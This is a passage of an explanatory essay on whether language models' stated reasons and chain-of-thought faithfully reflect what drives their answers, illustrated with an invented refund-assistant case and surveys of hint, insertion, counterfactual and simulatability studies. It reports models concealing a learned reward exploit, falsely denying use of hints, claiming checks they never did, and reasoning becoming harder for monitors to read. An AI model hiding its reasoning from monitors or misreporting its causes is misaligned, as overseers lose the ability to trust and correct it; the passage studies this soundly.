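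Those small models evidently could not do the multiplication task above in a single pass. But the refund decision takes only two facts and one rule, so a current model can surely make it without writing anything first. The model can therefore leave the promise out of its reasoning text and still reach the same decision.

One can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by making it answer without any. If it does just as well, the text wasn't necessary, although the model may still rely on it when it is there. If accuracy collapses, the model needed the text, but a reader may not be able to follow it. In the mortgage task that Cahlik and colleagues used, the whole record for one application was "1,0,0,0,1".

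OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how training and architecture are changing how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning text. It uses two proxies, the model's capability when it writes no reasoning and its controllability, the degree to which it can shape its reasoning text, for example to hide something from a monitor. OpenAI found that capability without written reasoning is higher when the base model, the network after pretraining, predicts text better (has lower perplexity). Some architecture changes also increased this capability. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can raise controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

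The finding about perplexity is more worrying because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) presents further evidence that lower perplexity goes with less monitorable chains of thought. If so, ordinary progress would keep widening the range of questions that models can answer without reasoning text.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is less settled. In 2025, OpenAI studied two of its large training runs and found no material decline in how well monitors could read the reasoning. In March 2026, it still found that controllability was low and fell with further training. These results don't strictly contradict the November study, which reports what reinforcement learning can do and relies on proxies that OpenAI calls imperfect. A model that could work without written reasoning, or disguise it, may still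 write down what it is doing. The forecast is uncertain, but it seems reasonable to measure plans against it.

The loudest dispute has been over architecture. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique in GPT-6 Astra would make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, passes the text through the same layers repeatedly, which adds steps without adding words. The writer Sebastian Raschka disagrees in an essay that appears in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*. He accepts that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, as OpenAI's documentation acknowledges, but sees no evidence that the architecture is the cause. He argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less of their reasoning. The same article quotes OpenAI's chief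 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of computation in current leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The November study gives some support to the general worry about architecture, but it doesn't show that recurrent depth made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

Developers may also be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's output. This made the reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning text had been deliberately degraded in earlier training. But a text can be informative about a reply without having produced it, so the method is more useful for predicting the refund than for finding its cause.

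### Raw reasoning and the summary

The reasoning that a customer can read is often a summary of the raw reasoning, and the program that writes the summary may have its own instructions about what to leave out. In the refund case, the raw reasoning might contain "a colleague already promised this, so refusing would look bad", and the summary might read "Checking the returns policy". The summary would then be unfaithful even if the raw reasoning was faithful.

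Companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold the raw reasoning text. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes how OpenAI tries to stop outsiders from training their own models on it. OpenAI found that small models learned more from exact reasoning than from high-level summaries, which suggests that the summaries leave out useful information. However, the experiment measured skill at coding and security tasks, not whether the stated reasons were accurate. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong.

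One of these measures also limits what an outsider can test. If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's interface automatically drops the reasoning that followed it. A shop can still delete the promise and let the assistant reason afresh, which shows whether the promise affects the answer overall. To learn whether the promise affects the answer through the reasoning text or independently of it, the shop would have to delete the promise but keep the original reasoning. That requires access to the raw text, which the provider has, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines.

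## Testing whether the stated reasons changed the reply

When the assistant gives the fault as its reason for a refund, the shop can run the same conversation without the fault, then without the promise, and see what happens to the refunds. The full procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate causes. Include whatever a sceptical reader would suspect as well as the reasons in the explanation, because the test can't expose an omitted cause that nobody thought of.
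2. Write one changed context per candidate, removing that cause and leaving the rest alone. Write one more with a harmless edit, such as a reworded greeting.
3. Sample many replies from every version, and ask for an explanation after each reply to the original.
4. Measure how far each change moves the share of replies that grant the refund.
5. Count how often the explanations name each cause, and compare the counts with the shifts.

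The test includes the harmless edit because models react to trivial changes in wording. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that testers should treat this sensitivity as a separate source of variation. If changing only the greeting moves the refund rate by 10 points, a 10-point shift after another edit is little evidence that the edited detail mattered.

Suppose the shop draws 100 replies from each version and gets these invented results:

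| Version of the context | Refunds granted | Fall in refunds | Explanations of the original replies that name the removed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 of 100 | n/a | n/a |
| Promise removed | 35 of 100 | 55 points | 8 of 100 |
| Fault removed | 80 of 100 | 10 points | 96 of 100 |

The promise changes the refund rate more than five times as much as the fault does, yet the explanations rarely mention the promise. With samples of this size, the 95 percent interval is about 44 to 66 points for the promise and about 0 to 20 for the fault. The shop can be confident that the promise matters more than the fault, but not that removing the fault makes any difference while the promise is there. If the refund rate still fell by 10 points when the fault was removed, about 1,000 replies per version would narrow the fault's interval to between 7 and 13 points.

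Ten of the 100 explanations are for refusals, but excluding them makes little difference. Even if all ten name the fault, so do at least 86 of the 90 explanations for refunds. A manager who believed these explanations would expect a customer with a faulty kettle to get a refund even without the promise, but only 35 in 100 do. Some of the explanations may still be right, because the fault alone may have been enough in a similar share of the original conversations, but the transcripts don't show which ones.

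A single pair of replies would not establish any of this. If the true refund rates are 90 percent with the promise and 35 percent without it, 58.5 percent of pairs will show a refund with the promise and a refusal without it. In another 31.5 percent, both replies grant the refund, and the promise seems irrelevant. Testing the fault the same way gives a refund followed by a refusal in 18 percent of pairs, but 9 percent of pairs show that pattern even when nothing changes. Always taking the most probable token would remove this noise, but could also hide a fall in the refund rate from 90 to 55 percent, because a refund would still be the more likely outcome.

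### Causes that work together

Removing one cause at a time can understate its effect when another cause can produce the same reply. Suppose the shop also removes the promise and the fault together, and refunds fall to 5 in 100. The fault then adds 30 points when there is no promise (from 5 to 35) but only 10 when there is one (from 80 to 90), an average of 20. The same calculation gives the promise 65 points, and the two averages add up to the full 85-point difference between 5 and 90. This is the Shapley value again, applied to two causes instead of many words.

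In an extreme case, either cause alone would always produce a refund. Removing only one would then change nothing, and a careless tester would conclude that neither mattered. Testing combinations avoids this mistake, but ten candidate causes have 1,024 combinations, so in practice testers have to choose the ones they suspect matter.

### Planted hints

In published tests, researchers usually plant a cause, so they know what a faithful explanation should mention. Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes its prompts, which either suggest an answer or show worked examples in which the answer is always (A). The model then reasons and answers. If the planted feature changes the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the explanation counts as unfaithful.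 *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with the foundational demonstration that modern language models systematically give such unfaithful explanations.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the pattern, and so shouldn't be expected to report it. Even if they are right, the explanation still leaves out what changed the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic applied the design to two reasoning models, which write a long reasoning text before they answer. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, an answer inside fake metadata, or a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. After checking that the models used the hints, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. For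 the class of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1.

Anthropic also trained models in settings that rewarded a planted wrong answer. The models learned to give that answer in over 99 percent of cases, but in most settings their written reasoning mentioned this exploit less than 2 percent of the time. Anthropic fairly acknowledges that the scenarios were contrived, the tasks were quizzes, and the questions were easy enough that the models could answer them without written reasoning.

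*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that acknowledgements of misleading hints appeared more often in models' reasoning text than in their answers. It covers 12 open-weight reasoning models and 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced. In 55.4 percent of these cases, an acknowledgement appeared in the reasoning text but not in the answer. It appeared only in the answer in 0.5 percent of cases and in neither place in 11.8 percent. A customer who saw only the answers would therefore have seen no acknowledgement of the hint in about 67 percent of cases.

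The scoring may partly explain the large gap between these figures and Anthropic's. Another model usually judges whether a text that mentions a hint also relies on it. A newer Claude model rates far more of the reasoning in the same R1 transcripts as faithful than an older one, so R1's 39 percent is better read as a rough figure. Models released in 2026 still follow planted hints, though wrong ones less often than right ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mention them, but OpenAI releases only a summary of their reasoning, which may omit such mentions.

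### Inserted words

Changes of wording less conspicuous than a hint can also change a model's answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-base, a small language model, to classify inputs and explain its predictions in the style of human explanations. They then used a second network to insert words until the prediction changed, and counted the new explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention those words. In one example, the model compared a sentence about a man in a black suit with one about "a tall person in a suit". Inserting "blue" before "suit" in the second sentence changed the prediction from "neutral" to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

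On a set of common-sense questions, for up to 46.38 percent of test examples, the network found an insertion of this kind that the explanation didn't mention. Adding random adjectives and adverbs to the search raised the figure to 59.04 percent. An example counts if any attempted insertion succeeds, so a longer search gives a higher percentage. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading this percentage as the overall rate of unfaithful explanations.

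They also tested whether the stated reason was sufficient by building a new input from the explanation alone. On a task where the model picks which of two sentences defies common sense, the new input changed the prediction in 22.7 to 40.3 percent of cases, depending on how they had trained the model. The refund case already contains a similar test. Without the promise, the fault, which is the assistant's stated reason, leads to a refund only 35 times in 100.

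The insertion test has a loophole, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out. A model that repeats its whole input as its explanation gets a perfect score, because it mentions every inserted word. An informative explanation has to mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. The test also ignores the size of a change. A shift from 49 to 51 percent counts if it changes the most probable answer, while a shift from 1 to 49 percent does not. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the impact of insertion i as

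I_i = ½ Σ_c |P(c) − P′(c)|

where P(c) and P′(c) are the probabilities of answer c before and after the insertion. They set M_i to 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and to 0 otherwise, and compute the correlation between the two over all insertions:

r = Σ_i (I_i − Ī)(M_i − M̄) / √[Σ_i (I_i − Ī)² · Σ_i (M_i − M̄)²]

Zero means that the correlation detects no relationship between the mentions and impact. With only two outcomes, such as refund and refusal, I is the change in the refund rate, so it is 0.55 for the promise and 0.10 for the fault. Correlating these two values with the 200 yes-or-no records of whether an explanation named each cause gives −0.88. Two causes are far too few to score an assistant in general, but the negative sign shows that this one tends to name the weak cause and omit the strong one.

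Siegel and colleagues tried the measure on three sizes of Llama 2, and it reversed the insertion test's ranking of two tasks. With the largest model, explanations failed the insertion test 24.1 percent of the time on five-option common-sense questions and 29.3 percent of the time on e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. The common-sense explanations therefore looked more faithful, but their correlation was only 0.083, compared with 0.411 on e-SNLI. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential and unimportant words alike.

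The correlation also favours terse explanations when few inserted words influence the prediction, because it then mainly penalises needless mentions. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, tested 75 models and found that most random insertions do almost nothing. On one task, only 1.4 percent changed the prediction of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Suppose a model mentions 80 percent of influential words and 20 percent of the others. By the paper's formula, it scores 0.60 if half the insertions matter but only about 0.15 if one in a hundred does, although its explanations are equally informative in both cases.

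The 2025 paper's replacement, F-AUROC, compares the two mention rates directly, across prompts for shorter and longer explanations. It runs from 0.5 for uninformative mentions to 1 for perfect ones. Larger models scored better within each family, and models that were better at the tasks also gave more faithful explanations on every measure. But Siegel and colleagues note that on common-sense tasks, the true reason for an accurate model's answer is usually also the plausible one, so a plausible explanation is likely to be faithful. In the refund case the true reason and the plausible one differ, so results from common-sense questions are weak evidence about it.

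### Edits that change more than one thing

Random insertions often produce strange sentences, such as one about a teacher who wants her class to "exultantly enjoy a field trip". In 2024 Siegel and colleagues kept only the 20 percent that a language model judged most natural. A year later they found that many of those were still highly unnatural, and kept only 5 percent. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions for each input that are more coherent than random ones. This makes the text more natural, but Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that synthetic text can contain hidden patterns that a model exploits. They also warn that unnatural text can cause refusals unrelated to the edit's meaning.

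Even a natural edit may change the prediction indirectly. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word could make the model attend to another part of the input, which then decides the answer. They presume the explanation should still mention the insertion, since the prediction changed when it appeared. That is reasonable if "cause" means whatever made the difference, but it doesn't show how the insertion changed the prediction.

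The shop example has the same problem. Deleting "has stopped heating" leaves a customer asking to return a kettle after 40 days without giving a reason, and the assistant may react to the oddness of the request. Replacing the phrase with "is the wrong colour" sounds more natural but introduces a new reason. Using several different edits for each cause is safer than using one. If they all lower refunds by similar amounts, the removal of the cause is the most likely explanation.

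### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

For reasoning text, a tester can edit the reasoning and leave the context unchanged. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model trained as a dialogue assistant, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model write the rest of the reasoning.

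The written steps clearly affected the model's answer to one algebra problem. In the problem, 30 percent of a population own a television, and 24 percent of those own at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. When the experimenters changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model worked out 6 percent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 percent.

In the table, a reliance score of 0 would mean that the edit never changed the answer.

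| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Reliance, reasoning cut short | Reliance, mistake added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
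| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on the three science sets. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy, and with paraphrases, which left accuracy about the same. For this model, the benefit of reasoning did not come from extra computing time alone or from information hidden in the exact wording.

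On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models often reason less faithfully. This is compatible with the finding that larger models explain themselves more faithfully, because the two results are about different properties. Siegel and colleagues call an explanation causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and use "explanatory faithfulness" for whether it correctly describes how the model decided. A strong model that needs no written steps for an easy question will score low on Lanham's tests even if every step it writes is an accurate description. An explanation written after the reply can't be causally faithful, but it can still accurately describe how the model decided.

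Later work supports this reading of the 2023 results. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that answers stay the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model starts with a strong belief, whereas unfaithfulness is more likely when its belief is weak. An unchanged answer is therefore a poor sign of unfaithful reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but can otherwise be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that needing the reasoning differs from being constrained by it. Cutting the reasoning short tests whether the model needs it, and planting an error tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what follows.

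A shop with access to the raw reasoning could change "the kettle is faulty, so the exception applies" to "the kettle works, so no exception applies" and have the assistant continue from there. If the assistant still granted the refund about as often, its decision would not depend on the written appeal to the fault.

### Reversed questions on ordinary prompts

All of these tests alter the prompt or the reasoning, so they might exaggerate how often ordinary explanations fail. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by asking plain factual questions in both orders. For example, it asked whether one place lies south of another and then whether the second lies south of the first, where exactly one answer should be yes.

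When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no 198 times out of 200. It gave the correct reason, that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it still answered no 126 times out of 200, although the correct answer is yes. One of those replies replaced the hemisphere argument with the claim that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

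The study used 4,834 pairs and ten replies to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if it met three conditions: accuracy differed by at least 50 points between the two orders, the model's answers to questions of that type leaned at least 5 points towards yes or no, and accuracy was lower in the order where that lean favoured the wrong answer.

| Model | Pairs flagged as unfaithful |
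|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 reasoning tokens | 0.25% |
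| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 reasoning tokens | 0.04% |

These rates are much lower than the hint results, but the two aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. Anthropic counted omissions among answers that a hint had already changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues counted flagged pairs among all pairs, including the many that the model got right. Their test also can't detect a false reason given for a correct answer, as in the refund case.

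Some flagged pairs may not be evidence of unfaithful reasoning. Changing the word order could change which facts a model recalls, and its stated reasons could then accurately reflect how it reached each answer. However, across the eight models with enough flagged pairs, the model cited consistent facts and changed only its argument in a median of 18 percent of those pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of the pairs in their data are still ambiguous, so I would put little weight on the ranking of models whose rates are well below that.

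The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave conversation to future work. One could run a rough version for the shop by asking the assistant whether the customer is entitled to a refund and, in a fresh conversation, whether the shop is entitled to refuse one. If the assistant often answered yes to both, emphasizing the promise in one set of reasons and the 30-day limit in the other, that would suggest that it was fitting its reasons to its answers.

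### Omission and falsehood

Most of the failures in these tests are omissions. Every explanation leaves something out, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible when the hint only tips a close decision, but less so when the unmentioned cause accounts for 55 points and the stated one for 10. A preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions Anthropic found either, since the unfaithful reasoning texts were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones.

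Some explanations are false. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes reasoning models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" when their answers demonstrably used the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar case in competition mathematics. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the correct final answer, but it tried only one example, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every remaining case, although its text contained no such examination.

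A direct follow-up question can separate the two kinds of failure. If the shop asks "Did the promise affect your decision?", the assistant can admit it or deny it, and a denial would be false given the refund rates. But the question also reveals what the shop suspects, and an assistant that tends to agree with people may say yes whether or not the promise mattered. The shop should therefore also ask about something that made no difference in the counterfactuals, such as the greeting.

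### Do these tests measure only self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests measures faithfulness. Each test compares a model's outputs with one another, so it can show only whether the model is consistent with itself. A model that produced its answers and explanations by separate internal processes would still pass if the two happened to agree. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They also ran the existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely from test to test.

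Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, computes how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how well the two sets of contributions match. It needs no specially written edits, although it still masks tokens to calculate the contributions. They don't claim that it measures faithfulness either.

The objection is right about the internal computation but goes too far for claims about the context. A listener told "I approved this because the kettle is faulty" would normally expect fewer refunds for working kettles, or at least reliable refunds for faulty ones when no promise was made. The shop can measure both directly, and doing so tests what causes the reply, not just whether two texts agree. The objection is still right that passing such a test doesn't guarantee faithfulness to the internal computation. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their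 own test as necessary but not sufficient for such faithfulness.

More counterfactuals can narrow down how the model reached its reply without anyone inspecting the model's internals. The promise might matter as a binding commitment or as a sign of what the customer expects. To find out which, the shop could replace the colleague with a neighbour who told the customer that a refund was certain. If refunds stay near 90 in 100, the binding commitment can't be the main explanation, and if they fall to about 35, the customer's expectation alone isn't enough. This is close to testing whether an explanation predicts other replies, which measures such as normalized simulatability gain quantify.

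Evidence from inside the model can go beyond self-consistency because it can describe the network's state before any explanation exists. Arcuschin and colleagues found that a model's lean towards yes or no was partly present in its activations before the reasoning began. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a similar result by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used probes, small classifiers that read activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted whether it would use a planted hint. They were as accurate as another language model that had read the entire reasoning text. But a probe can pick up information that the network holds and never uses. To show that the early lean produces the answer, researchers would have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes too.

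## Testing whether an explanation predicts other replies

A manager may read the assistant's explanations to predict how it will respond to the next customer. Researchers can judge an explanation by how much it improves simulatability, an observer's ability to predict the system's other replies. An explanation can improve simulatability even if the rule it states isn't sensible. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is poor, but anyone who knows it can tell when the model will refuse too much or too little.

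The assistant's explanation, which cites the fault, does badly by this standard. In the invented results above, a manager who relied on it would make wrong predictions about faulty kettles without a promise and about working kettles with one, for which the assistant pays 80 times in 100.

### The procedure and the formula

The observer can be a person, but large studies mostly use another language model, known as a predictor or simulator. The test has five steps:

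1. Give the system an input, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Choose a related input that differs in a few details.
3. Show the observer the original input, the original answer and the related input, and ask what the system will answer to the related input.
4. Ask again with the explanation added.
5. Run the system on the related input and check both predictions.

The observer has to predict the system's answer even when that answer seems wrong.

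*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help a reader predict their other answers. Its main measure, precision, is how often the model answers as its explanation leads the reader to expect, leaving out inputs for which the explanation gives no basis for a guess. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect the same model to say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

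Precision has no baseline, so an explanation gets credit for predictions that the observer would have got right anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare the two predictions and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible. They call the result normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A_with and A_without are the observer's accuracy with and without the explanation. Suppose the shop tests 100 pairs of refund conversations, and an observer predicts 70 decisions correctly without the explanations and 79 with them. The explanations deliver 9 of the 30 points available:

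NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means that they made the predictions less accurate overall.

The 9-point gain is a net figure. If the explanations corrected 14 predictions and made 5 correct ones wrong, the 95 percent interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 17 points, so 100 pairs are barely enough to show a gain. The division can also make a small improvement look large, since a rise from 95 to 96.5 percent also gives 0.30. The estimate gets noisier as the baseline approaches 100 percent.

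### Eighteen models and 7,000 pairs of questions

Mayne and colleagues turned seven datasets into questions with two possible answers. Six consist of short records about patients, employees, incomes or bank customers. One question, for example, is whether an employee with a given age, salary, tenure and commute will leave soon. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. For the six sets of records, the related question used another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

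Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered each question once and explained the answer. Five models served as predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows results for ten of the eighteen.

| Model explaining itself | Predictors correct without explanation | Predictors correct with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong with explanation |
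|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
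| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Explanations from all eighteen models helped on average, with normalized gains ranging from 11.0 percent to 36.5 percent. The highest gain was for Gemma 3 4B, whose explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

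The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 percent on the diabetes questions but only 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions significantly worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4 percent. A shop therefore can't assume that a model with a good average gain explains its refund decisions well.

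These were all binary decisions, mostly about structured records, not open conversation. The refund decision is also binary, but the customer's message might contain a dozen details that nobody has sorted into features.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little too strong, because an explanation counts even if all five predictors were also wrong without it, so some of these explanations may have been useless rather than misleading.

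In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Claude cited "the principle of not taking active measures to cause direct harm", and GPT-5.2 also preferred staying on course. When the sexes were swapped, both models chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. A reader of either explanation would have predicted that the models would choose to continue again.

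Each model answered each version only once, so any one of these reversals could be due to chance. In general, though, randomness in the answers doesn't explain most of the errors. Mayne and colleagues sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the normalized gain for a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer. It was 77.8 percent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 percent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 percent for the models' explanations.

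On the income questions, misleading explanations were more common when the related record changed a person's education or occupation, but not when it changed race, sex or age. In one of the exceptions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married and gave her executive job as the main reason. It reversed the prediction for a divorced Black woman with the same job, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

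### What the predictors already know

The size of the gain depends partly on the predictor. Without explanations, the predictors expected answers to change too often. When the model gave the same answer to both questions, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 percent of the time, and explanations reduced this to 20.4 percent. Mayne and colleagues count this as correcting a bias. But an explanation could also reduce these errors just by making the original answer sound firm, even if it describes none of the model's criteria correctly.

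GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two strongest predictors, started at 78 to 79 percent accuracy and improved by about 5 points, while the other three started at 65 to 68 percent and improved by 11 or 12. The stronger two had less room to improve, but they also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement, about 23 or 24 percent compared with 33 to 36 percent for the others, as calculated from these accuracies.

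The evidence closest to ordinary chatbot use is less favourable. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) started mainly from real users' prompts. An AI investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in the replies, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

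Simulators then predicted, with or without the model's own explanation, whether a given edit would change such a behaviour. Explanations from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not improve the predictions of any of the five simulators, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may explain the contrast with the earlier result. They chose odd behaviours and mistakes, and a model that misreads a function because of its parameter names is unlikely to be able to report that it did so. Explanations of routine refunds might be more useful, but the gains on tidy records are not good evidence of this.

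### Explanations borrowed from other models

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any reasonable explanation of an answer would help a predictor as much as the model's own. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by margins ranging from 1.7 points of normalized gain for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5.

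In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had only just joined, while Claude's emphasized her low pay in an entry-level job given her age and degree. In the related record, where she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got each model's second answer right when given that model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

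However, explanations borrowed from other models produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain from the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore comes from information another capable model could supply, such as which features of a record usually matter.

### Privileged self-knowledge

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to privileged self-knowledge, which is information about a model that the model can use but an outside observer can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as a human example, since people know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues see evidence of introspection because the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3, the only family in the comparison that writes no reasoning text.

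The advantage is real, but the experiment doesn't fully support this explanation of it. The other models explained their own decisions rather than the target's, and they had not been given the target's answers to other questions, so the comparison doesn't show what a well-informed outsider could do.

A model's answer and explanation can also match because both come from the same weights. If training taught GPT-5.2 that new employees often quit, it would tend to predict that a new employee will leave and to mention tenure when asked why. It could write that explanation by judging the employee's record again, without any information from the computation that produced its answer. The experiment also randomly varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer. When the explanation came first, it could have influenced the answer directly.

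Binder and colleagues devised a fairer test, which trains a target model and a second model on the same record of the target's behaviour. If the target then predicts its own behaviour better than the second model does, it must be using something that the record doesn't contain.

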